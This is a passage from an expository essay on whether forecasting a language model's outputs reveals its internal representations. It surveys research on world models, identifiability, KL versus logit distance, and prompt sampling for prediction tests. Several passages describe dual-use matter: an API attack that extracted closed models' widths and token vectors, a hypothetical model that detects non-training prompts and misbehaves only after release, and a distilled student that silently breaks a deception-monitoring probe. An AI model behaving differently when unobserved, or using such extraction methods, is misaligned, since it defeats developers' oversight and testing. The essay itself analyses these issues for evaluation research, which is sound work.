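The result most relevant to imperfect predictors comes from *Transformers learn factored representations* by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026). They combined five small sources so that each of 432 tokens encoded one symbol from every source, with nothing to indicate to the network that there were five. A complete belief about all five together varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. If the sources are independent, the separate beliefs lose no information, and the network settled on about 10 dimensions. The researchers then linked the sources so that keeping separate beliefs would make predictions worse. Networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions only gradually, as further training reduced their errors. Partway through training, such a network has a good map of each source but still represents the connections between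 them poorly.

### Board games, taxi rides and the next legal move

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. The trained networks nearly always predicted legal moves, and a probe, a simple model trained on a network's activations, could recover the position on the board. Many people took this as evidence that learning to predict moves had given a network an internal map of the board.

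Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that such tests are too easy. They relied on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It implies that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is possible from one but not the other. That sequence may have to be long. Two states can allow the same next steps but different longer continuations, so checking only the next step can't show whether a predictor distinguishes them.

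Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because a column only closes when it is full. Scoring all seven probabilities wouldn't reveal the problem much sooner. If the players choose at random among the open columns, 1/7 is exactly the right forecast until the first column fills up. As with the even process, perfect prediction would be conclusive. Vafa and colleagues proved that a predictor that always identifies exactly which next moves are possible has also recovered all the rules for longer sequences.

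Their main experiment used the pickup and dropoff points of real New York taxi rides and a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote out routes between these points as lists of directions such as "east" or "north". They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some noise to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes. They ran two tests based on the theorem. The compression test takes two different routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different situations, and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are allowed after one route but not the other. A perfect score on either test is 1. Finally, they forced the networks to take detours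 by replacing some of the networks' turns with other legal turns.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with noise | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

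A probe could read the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time in all three networks, so all three would have passed the older tests. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted the routes from the network trained on random routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a check, they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. So occasional errors by a network with the right map would not explain the distortions.

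The detour results are less surprising than they look, because the network trained on shortest routes had almost never seen a driver go the wrong way. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes could fail there, since the causal-state theorem applies only to pasts that can occur. The compression scores are harder to explain away, because the best way to finish a trip from an intersection doesn't depend on how the driver got there.

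In 2025, Teoh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random routes, training for six passes through the data instead of one. Every network they trained got the next turn right 100% of the time. The network with standard training scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes stayed valid when detours replaced three-quarters of the turns. A transformer also trained to predict its own next internal vector scored 0.71, and 95% of its routes stayed valid. A network trained by another method scored only 0.32 on compression. More training therefore probably improves the map, but networks with the same perfect score on the next turn can have maps of very different quality.

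The Othello results have changed in the same way. When Vafa and colleagues gave their tests to Li's two networks, the one trained on randomly generated games did well, and detours hardly affected it. The one trained on championship games failed to group most of the openings that lead to the same board, and it broke down as soon as they introduced detours. Earlier tests had shown little difference between the two networks. A plausible reason for the gap is that random play reaches strange positions, where only the rules help, while expert play stays near familiar ones.

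In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) returned to Othello. They trained networks on game transcripts, then gave each one a small extra task whose answer depended only on the board. A network that represents a game as a board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. The transformer did so no more often than one with no Othello training (both scored about 0.7 out of 1), although the training did help four other network designs. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. They concluded that the network had often recovered "enough of" the board to work out the next move, which is about as much of a map as its training required.

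### Planets without gravity

In the 2025 paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. The transformer was extremely accurate even for solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the planet's mass times the sun's mass, divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned this law while training to predict orbits should have learned the new task quickly. Its predictions were poor even for our own solar system, where the researchers had given it 1% of the true forces. They also trained the network further on 10,000 solar systems and used software that searches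 for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. The software found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended on a mass but not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

Part of this failure may be due to the task rather than the network. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its own mass hardly affects its path, so the network could predict the path almost perfectly without learning the mass. But the force can't be calculated without it. The missing mass can't explain the whole failure, because the direction of the force and the way it changes along a single orbit depend only on the positions, which the network predicted very well. Still, the experiment shows that near-perfect prediction can leave out the quantity that a physicist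 would call the explanation.

### From networks to people who predict networks

The causal-state theorem applies poorly to a team that forecasts a language model. It concerns what a predictor has to remember, but the team has the whole prompt in front of it. The theorem also assumes that a predictor has no information besides the past, while the team may have the target model's weights and training data. The counting argument still applies, so the team needs some general method for getting from prompts to probabilities, but the argument doesn't require that anybody understand the method.

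The exact causal states of a language model would also make a useless map. "The capital of Australia is" and "Australia's capital city is" mean the same thing, but a model will almost certainly give Canberra a slightly different probability after each, which puts them in different causal states. Nearly every prompt would have its own state. A useful map has to ignore small differences like this, so it can only support near-exact prediction. Many different groupings of prompts give small errors, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

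The experiments on trained networks are good evidence about predictors that are themselves networks. People may do better, since they look for rules and get bored with tables. But the history of astronomy suggests that people can predict well for a long time with a wrong or incomplete map. Teoh and colleagues recall that Ptolemy's model, with the Earth at the centre, accurately predicted what people saw in the sky while implying that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. Kepler's ellipses gave nearly perfect orbits, but he couldn't explain why planets followed them, and the explanation came only with Newton.

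Turner's test is stricter in one way than most of these experiments, because it scores whole distributions and not just whether the most likely next step is legal. That should rule out some of the crudest methods, but it would barely penalize the table for the even process, which gets every probability exactly right except after 20 ones in a row.

Even a team that predicted perfectly might have a map only of the target's behaviour, not of its mechanism. The name "causal states" is misleading here, because Shalizi and Crutchfield define them entirely by the probabilities of what comes next. They call their notion of cause "purely phenomenological", meaning that it describes which events follow which, not what produces them. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can produce the same sequence of symbols.

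A machine that works quite differently from the one with states A and B could also produce the even process. This machine picks the length of each run of ones in advance, choosing zero with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, four with probability 1/8 and so on. It then writes that many ones and adds a 0. Its output has exactly the same probabilities as the first machine's, but it has a counter that fixes when each run will end. An observer who predicts its output as well as anyone can will never find out that the counter exists.

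A predictor's internal map can also be much larger than the mechanism it predicts. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes a source with only three internal states whose optimal predictor must distinguish infinitely many. Each 1 in the output reveals the source's current state. After each 0 that follows, the source could be in either of two states, with probabilities that depend on the number of 0s since the last 1. Someone who mistook the optimal predictor's map for a diagram of the source would wrongly conclude that the source was infinitely complicated.

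A language model can't have a hidden counter in quite this way, since it computes each distribution from the text alone, which anyone can read. The same gap can still exist within a single computation, as it did for the clock-arithmetic network. To predict the even process, a network could count the 1s since the last 0 and check whether the total is even, or it could flip a switch at every 1 without counting them. A team that had correctly forecast all the network's outputs would know that it tracks parity, but not which method it uses.

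## Do two models with the same outputs work the same way inside?

A network that counts 1s and a network that flips a switch can have identical outputs, so even perfect prediction doesn't always reveal a network's method. Prediction does reveal a lot about a language model's last layer, because only one simple step separates that layer from the output. If two models give exactly the same probabilities after every text, then under a mild condition their last layers hold the same vectors, written in different coordinates. This result, called linear identifiability, requires exact agreement, and models that agree almost exactly can still have very different last layers.

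### Why exact agreement fixes the last layer

A model has a vector f(x) for each text x and a vector g(y) for each token y. The token's logit is their dot product, f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose two models use vectors with the same number of entries, d, and always give the same probabilities. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues published a theorem about such pairs in 2021, which Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues review in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025). The argument has four steps.

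1. Pick any token as a reference. For every other token y, take the logarithm of its probability divided by the reference token's probability. This number, the token's gap, equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(reference)), because softmax divides both probabilities by the same total.
2. The two models give the same probabilities, so they also give the same gaps.
3. Pick d tokens whose difference vectors, g(y) − g(reference), point in independent directions, so that no combination of some of them produces another. Their gaps give d equations for the d unknown entries of f(x), and these equations have exactly one solution.
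4. Let L and L′ be tables (matrices) whose columns are the difference vectors of the two models. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), which means that f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. A depends only on the token vectors, so it is the same for every text.

The theorem requires that the text vectors and the difference vectors each span the whole space, meaning they don't all lie in a flat slice of it. Nielsen and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It can hold only if there are more tokens than dimensions, as is easily true of language models. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, and its vectors have at most 1,600 entries. The condition also guarantees that A is invertible, so you can convert vectors in either direction without losing information.

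A small example has two dimensions and three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with "maybe" as the reference. In the first model, the difference vectors are (1, 0) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no". In the second, they are (1, 0) and (1, 1). A text whose gaps are 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no" must have the vector (3, 1) in the first model and (3, −2) in the second. A text with gaps of −1 and 3 has the vector (−1, 3) in the first model and (−1, 4) in the second. In both cases, subtracting the first entry of the first model's vector from its second entry, and leaving the first entry unchanged, gives the second model's vector.

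A conversion like this keeps straight lines straight, so if a straight line separates questions from statements in one model, another separates them in the other. But it can change angles and distances. The vectors for the two texts in the example are at right angles in the first model and about 138° apart in the second. Researchers often use this angle to measure how similarly a model treats two texts, but the outputs don't determine it.

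*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) applies the theorem to probes. If a linear probe can detect some property in one model's last layer, a matching linear probe on the other model will give every text the same score, even if their architectures are quite different. So someone who knew a model's exact outputs would know everything that linear probes could find in its last layer.

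The gaps are a version of the last layer, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. A perfect predictor could get the target model's text vector, in one possible set of coordinates, by listing the gaps for d suitable tokens. It could do this without knowing anything else about the target, but it would learn nothing beyond what the probabilities already contain.

### Models of different widths

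Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to models whose vectors have different numbers of entries. If a model has three-entry vectors and the third entry of every token vector is zero, then the third entry of a text vector is multiplied by zero in every logit. That entry could have any value without affecting the output, so a model with two-entry vectors could give the same probabilities.

Marconato and colleagues define a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions that affect its output. They prove that models with the same outputs have the same effective complexity, and that an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that affect the output. The other parts can differ in any way.

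Marconato and colleagues then asked which of the linear patterns that researchers find in language models must appear in every model with the same outputs. One pattern is relational linearity. If a model has this pattern for the question "Is the text written in English?", one fixed linear formula (plus a constant) converts its vector for any text into its vector for that text followed by the question, at least in the directions that decide between the possible answers. A linear probe on the vector for the text alone can then give the probability that the model would answer "yes" rather than "no". They proved that if one model has this pattern in the directions that affect its output, every model with the same outputs has it too.

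In many models, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". If so, the log of the probability ratio between "easy" and "easiest" is always a fixed multiple of the log ratio between "lucky" and "luckiest", which anyone can check from the outputs. But if two models have the same outputs, these differences only need to be parallel in both models along the directions that affect the outputs. In the other directions, the vectors can point anywhere. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers studying real models keep finding vectors that look parallel in the whole space. They suggest that the architecture, the training method or the choice of dimension limits which models people get in practice, beyond what the outputs require.

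### What outsiders have learned from outputs

Attackers can use the simple structure of the last step to learn about models they can't inspect. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sent prompts to several closed models and worked out each model's width, which is the number of entries in its last-layer vectors. For each prompt they obtained a list of logits, one per token in the vocabulary. The list may be 100,000 numbers long, but the model computes it from a few thousand. Once the attacker has as many lists as the vectors have entries, every further list is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, this method gave a width of 2,047, and the true width is 2,048.

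OpenAI's service provided only the log-probabilities of the top few tokens, not full lists of logits. But it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, and Carlini and colleagues used this to reconstruct the full lists. They found that two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20, they also extracted all the token vectors of both models, up to a linear map they couldn't determine. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its token vectors would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

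GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but the attack found only 757. Carlini and colleagues traced the difference to the model itself, which effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. Its last layer therefore seems to have 11 directions that barely affect the output, and even an excellent predictor of its tokens would not need to account for them.

Longer outputs contain more structure. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) describes a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible continuation of several tokens. Each cell contains the log-probability of that continuation after that prompt. The paper found that a fairly small number of patterns can approximate the whole table in modern language models, and that the width of the last layer doesn't explain this.

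These are internal facts, but a predictor would need extremely accurate forecasts to discover them this way. Small random errors make every list of logits look independent of the others, which hides the point where new lists stop being independent. The developers in a prediction test also already know their model's width.

### How near agreement can hide a difference

No forecast of a language model will be exact, so it matters whether the theorem still holds approximately. Nielsen and colleagues proved that it doesn't when you measure error by KL divergence. They showed how to build pairs of models with as small a KL divergence between them as you like, even though no linear map comes close to turning one model's text vectors into the other's.

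The simplest version uses vectors with two entries, which you can draw as arrows. In the first model, the token vectors all have the same length and point in different directions, like the numbers on a clock face. Each text vector points close to the vector of its most likely next token. The second model has the same token vectors, but the tokens are swapped around the clock face. Each text vector moves with its most likely next token, keeping the same angle to it. Texts that continue with "cat" may therefore lie next to texts that continue with "dog" in the first model, but next to texts that continue with "car" in the second.

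Making all the token vectors longer increases the logits in proportion, so both models give nearly all the probability to the same most likely token. The KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the text vectors don't change. Nielsen and colleagues built such pairs of models and measured how similar their text vectors were with the mean canonical correlation, a score that is 1 when a linear map turns one set into the other and 0 when the two sets have no linear relation.

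| Length of token vectors | KL divergence (nats) | Similarity of text vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The difference between the models still shows in their outputs, but only in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. Suppose the target model gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "car" one in a trillion, with "cat" taking the rest. A forecast that swaps "dog" and "car" has a KL divergence of only 0.000014 nats, because KL divergence weights each token's error by the target's probability for it. Yet the forecast gets both words' probabilities wrong by a factor of a million, and it wrongly suggests that the target model treats "car" as closer to "cat" than "dog" is.

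This theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. To see what training does, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The networks' similarity score was 0.55, although they performed about equally well on test images (losses of 1.19 and 1.18). This resembles the theorem's construction, but it is weak evidence that training produces such internal differences between networks with nearly identical outputs, because these two assigned very different probabilities to the categories (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats).

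Another of their experiments suggests that large models may be more alike inside. They trained 20 networks at each of several widths to sort points on a plane into categories. Wider networks had more similar last layers, and their outputs were closer on a measure stricter than KL divergence. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten categories, so which categories end up next to each other may have to be arbitrary, a problem that a model with thousands of dimensions can avoid.

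### Measuring error in logits

The obvious remedy is a measure of error that doesn't ignore rare tokens. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called the logit distance. For each text, you shift each model's logits so that they average zero, which doesn't affect the probabilities. You then subtract one model's logits from the other's, square the differences and add them up. The logit distance is the square root of the average of these sums over all texts. An examiner can calculate it from log-probabilities alone, so it works for forecasts as well as for models.

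The logit distance weights every token equally, however unlikely it is. In the example with "cat", "dog" and "car", the KL divergence is 0.000014 nats, but the logit distance is about 19.5.

A small logit distance guarantees similar last layers. If the vectors have m entries, the similarity score is at least

1 − (logit distance)² / (m × μ),

where μ is the variance of the target's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the m directions that they use. If the target barely uses one of its directions, μ is tiny and the forecast must be extremely accurate before the guarantee means anything. A similar theorem covers concepts. If a linear probe can detect a concept in one model, some linear probe can detect it in the other with an error that is at most proportional to the squared logit distance.

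A small logit distance also guarantees a small KL divergence, but the reverse guarantee is very weak. If no token in either model has a probability below τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1 in 50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 nats then guarantees only that the logit distance is below about 150. In real language models, most tokens are much less likely than 1 in 50,000, which makes the guarantee even weaker. Nielsen and colleagues showed that a better proof couldn't strengthen the guarantee much.

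Nielsen and colleagues tested the idea by distilling classifiers. Some student models minimised the KL divergence, and others minimised one of two versions of the logit distance. The models classified artificial points in seven categories, photographs in 100 categories, and computer-generated pictures of 33 kinds of birds. The teachers for the bird task had also learned to recognise 33 attributes, such as crest colour, and the researchers trained linear probes to find these attributes in the students' last layers.

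| Task | Network | Accuracy | Similarity to teacher | Attributes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | Teacher | 0.999 | – | – |
| | KL students | 0.999 | 0.58 | – |
| | Logit students | 0.999 | 0.999 | – |
| Photographs | Teacher | 0.54 | – | – |
| | KL students | 0.48 | 0.52 | – |
| | Logit students | 0.49 | 0.76–0.77 | – |
| Birds | Teacher | 0.91 | – | 0.92 |
| | KL students | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
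| | Logit students | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72–0.75 |

Guessing the attributes at random would give 0.03, so the KL students had lost nearly everything that linear probes could find in the teacher. They still named the birds slightly more accurately than the teacher did, so their answers showed no sign of the loss.

However, the results don't show that two equally good forecasts can differ this much inside. On the artificial points and the birds, the logit students also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. So the KL students were worse forecasters by the measure they were trained on, and accuracy was too crude to reveal it. The networks were also small classifiers, with last layers of 2 to 50 dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues had not yet tried language models and list this as the next step.

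The logit distance would be a demanding score for a prediction test. Turner suggested comparing forecasts with the model's log-probabilities, which comes close to the logit distance if every token counts equally. He also suggested grading only the most likely tokens, but that would discard the information that ties outputs to the last layer. Counting every token equally, however, would make a forecaster spend most of the effort on tokens that the model will almost never produce. Nielsen and colleagues warn that the probabilities of these tokens may be partly noise, and that a student model that copies them may just learn the noise. A team could therefore fail the test because it couldn't predict meaningless details.

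### Earlier layers

All of these theorems concern the last layer, whose output maps linearly to the logits. Most of the computation happens in earlier layers, and many different computations can produce the same final vector.

A network that multiplies a number by 2 and then by 3 always gives the same output as one that multiplies it by 6 and then by 1. But for an input of 1, the hidden value is 2 in the first network and 6 in the second. If noise adds 0.1 to the hidden value, the first network's output is off by 0.3 and the second's by 0.1. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses larger linear networks like these and shows that networks with identical outputs can differ in how sensitive they are to noise and in what a linear probe can find in their hidden layers.

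Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, found that outputs do constrain an earlier layer if the layers between it and the output hardly stretch or shrink distances. If those layers change distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, the earlier layers of two networks with the same outputs match after a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most √(2L + L²) times a constant. The error is at most 0.14 times that constant if distances change by up to 1%, and 0.46 times if they change by up to 10%.

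Nelson and colleagues say that this condition is hard to check, though some common training techniques push networks towards it. The condition probably fails badly over many layers of a language model. Very different texts can lead to nearly the same next-token predictions, and the later layers have to bring the vectors for those texts close together.

### Different methods for one task

Even tiny networks can learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some of the networks used the method earlier researchers had found, which places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 4 is at 120°, so 4 plus 4 gives 240°, the position of 8.

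Others used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza method. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on a single line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the point is on. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line. The networks solve this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

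Someone who forecast only the networks' answers couldn't tell the two methods apart, but their logits differ. With the clock method, the logit for a possible answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers to add and w depends on the circle. The pizza method multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so its logit for the correct answer gets smaller as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a network they suspected of using the pizza method, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

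This is the best case for Turner's hope that exact forecasts require some knowledge of the method. A forecaster would have to reproduce the dependence on a − b, which is a clue to how the network adds. Zhong and colleagues could interpret that clue because they had a second algorithm in mind that would produce it, and they also examined the network's internals. But a forecaster could fit the pattern with a table of corrections, without ever thinking of the pizza algorithm.

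Whether these networks work differently depends on how much detail you compare. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general procedure. Groups of neurons each favour a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the network outputs the answer that the groups have in common. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes settling such disputes by counting two explanations as equivalent if the networks that implement one are equivalent to those that implement the other.

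*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more dramatic example. It studies networks that take a pixel's position and output its colour. The resulting picture shows a network's output for every possible input, so you can see its entire behaviour at a glance. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues took a network of the same shape with random weights and trained it in the usual way to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

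The two networks look very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in an early layer, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network is a patchwork in which the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers without it. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the Picbreeder network, the mouth opened or an eye winked, whereas the same kind of change in the trained network just distorted the skull. The researchers selected the examples they show, but they also published the full set, and varying random combinations of weights gave similar results.

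Other researchers have found networks that converge on the same mechanism. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for the smallest part of a network's activity that is necessary and sufficient for a task. In six language models, it found that changing the activity along a single direction changed whether a verb agreed with its subject. The skull networks came from two very different processes, but most language models have similar architectures and learn from similar text, so they may be more alike inside than their outputs alone would guarantee.

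### Which differences matter later

Some internal differences can't matter. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the order of the attention heads within a layer is usually arbitrary, so the first head in one model may do the same job as the sixth in another. If a forecast gives a model's exact output for every possible prompt, and nobody ever changes the model, no hidden difference can make it do anything the forecast leaves out.

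Real forecasts are approximate, and an error that seems negligible can become important when people use the model in a new way. In the "cat" example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the KL divergence of the mistaken forecast about 500-fold, to 0.007 nats. At a temperature of 10, an unusual setting, it reaches 0.2 nats. The forecaster was already wrong about "dog" and "car" at temperature 1, but this had little effect because the target model rarely produced either word. A new prompt that makes "cat" impossible could expose the same mistake at the normal temperature.

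Internal differences also matter to people whose tools read a model's internals. A developer might use a linear probe to monitor a model for signs of deception, then replace the model with a cheaper student trained on its outputs. If the student resembled the KL students in the bird experiment, the old probe would stop working, and the developer couldn't tell from the student's answers. Training a new probe would barely help, because linear probes trained on those students recovered almost none of the attributes.

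The two skull networks draw the same picture until someone changes a weight, and then one draws a winking skull and the other draws a mess. Kumar and colleagues argue that such internal differences also affect learning. If a network represents a regularity once, further training can build on it, but if it has several separate versions, improving one won't improve the others. This is plausible, but they mostly argue by analogy from networks that each draw a single picture.

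Their evidence from language models comes from GPT-3's answers. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but when they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time instead of 9. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 had separate ways of adding different kinds of things. If so, the flaw was visible in its answers, and anyone who could predict its answer about the birds would have known that something was wrong with its arithmetic.

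## How small must the errors be, and which prompts must be tested?

Turner expected prediction to fall short mainly when the tolerance is too loose or the prompts are too similar. His 2023 post, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, doesn't specify a tolerance, so suppose that a predictor passes if its KL divergence averages at most 0.05 nats per prompt.

A limit of 0.05 nats is strict on ordinary prompts. A forecast with that error gives the target's tokens about 95% of the right probability on geometric average. Developers often compress models by rounding their weights, and *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found that simple rounding from 16 bits per weight to 4 produced a median divergence of 0.108 nats from the original outputs. A team that cheated by running a 4-bit copy of the target would therefore fail more often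 than not.

The same tolerance allows very large errors on rare prompts. A forecast that is off by 10 nats gives the target's tokens about 1/22,000 of the right probability. If that happens on one prompt in a thousand, it adds only 0.01 nats to the average. In a test with 300 prompts, the predictor can lose 15 nats in total, so it could lose 10 on a single prompt and still pass if its average loss on the other 299 was below 0.017 nats.

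A predictor can also limit how much it loses on any one prompt. If it spreads 1% of its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every token gets a probability of at least 2 in 10 million, and the predictor can't lose more than about 15 nats on any prompt. This adds at most 0.01 nats to its loss on the others. Such a predictor could be exactly right on most prompts, completely wrong on one in 400, and still pass.

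The average KL divergence limits how many forecasts can be far off, because KL divergence is never negative. If the average is 0.05 nats over all the prompts a model receives, at most 5% of the forecasts can be off by 1 nat or more, and at most 0.5% by 10 nats or more.

### A token that appears only outside the training data

The post *Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4?* argued that people who want to forecast GPT-4's text should study whatever the text is about, not transformers. One of its reasons was that a model's probabilities approach those of its training text as training goes on. A reader replied, with an example, that the probabilities could converge extremely slowly on some texts.

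A hypothetical model estimates, for every text, the chance that the text comes from the model's training data. If the chance is at least 1 in 100,000, the model predicts the next token normally. Otherwise, it gives 99% of the probability to the odd token "Xf" and shares the remaining 1% among tokens in the usual proportions.

Training would hardly penalise this rule. When a real training text triggers it by mistake, the correct token gets a hundredth of its usual probability, which raises the loss on that token by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the model's estimates are accurate and start from the assumption that training texts are at least as common as other texts, this happens to at most one training text in 100,000. The average loss then rises by at most 0.000046 nats. Lowering the threshold to 1 in 10 million would make this increase 100 times smaller.

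Whether a prediction test reveals the rule depends on where the prompts come from. Suppose a predictor forecasts the model perfectly, except that it omits the rule and gives "Xf" a probability of one in ten million. Each prompt that triggers the rule then adds about 16 nats to its loss. If the prompts come from the training data, this raises the average loss by at most 0.00016 nats, and a sample of a few hundred prompts will almost certainly contain none that trigger the rule. If the model can tell the prompts apart from its training data, nearly every forecast will be off by about 16 nats, so a single prompt is enough to expose the problem.

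Choosing better prompts helps more than tightening the tolerance. Felicio notes that models usually compute in 16-bit numbers, which round their logits to steps of between 0.0625 and 0.25. That rounding alone can shift a spread-out distribution by roughly 0.0002 to 0.003 nats, which is more than the rule adds on training texts.

The reader who proposed the example didn't think it mattered much for the models of the time. But a capable model could probably distinguish training texts from real use quite reliably, and could then produce the odd token often after release with little increase in its training loss. The example doesn't explain why training would create such a rule.

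### What 300 prompts can rule out

Suppose an examiner draws 300 prompts at random from those a deployed model receives and finds no surprises, meaning forecasts that are off by more than 1 nat. If surprises occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in 300 prompts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the examiner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

For a widely used model, 1% of messages is a lot. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, 1% of which is more than 25 million.

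| How often a behaviour occurs | Chance that it appears in 300 prompts | Cases in 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 25 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 25,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0003% | 25 |

An examiner needs about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. No team could make that many forecasts by hand. A team could write down what it knows about the model as a procedure and have a computer run it on every prompt, but the examiner would then have to make sure that the procedure wasn't just a copy of the model.

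The calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of real use. A kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of use will be missing from 74% of random samples of 300. An examiner could instead test 30 prompts of each of ten chosen kinds, but covering more kinds with the same 300 prompts reveals less about each. If 30 prompts of one kind produce no surprises, the examiner can conclude only that the rate of surprises for that kind is below about 10%.

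Prompts that mean the same thing can differ greatly in how likely they are to get a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. They estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the rewording most likely to get one. A team that correctly predicted a refusal of the original request might be badly wrong about that rewording.

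### Estimating what sampling misses

Several methods estimate the frequency of behaviours too rare to show up in a sample. All of them run the target model, so they aren't alternatives to a predictor in Turner's test, but they could help an examiner find out what the predictor should have forecast.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small transformers with one, two or four layers. They generated random prompts of eight kinds, such as strings of Python tokens, and asked how often a given token would get the highest logit. To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They picked 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to work.

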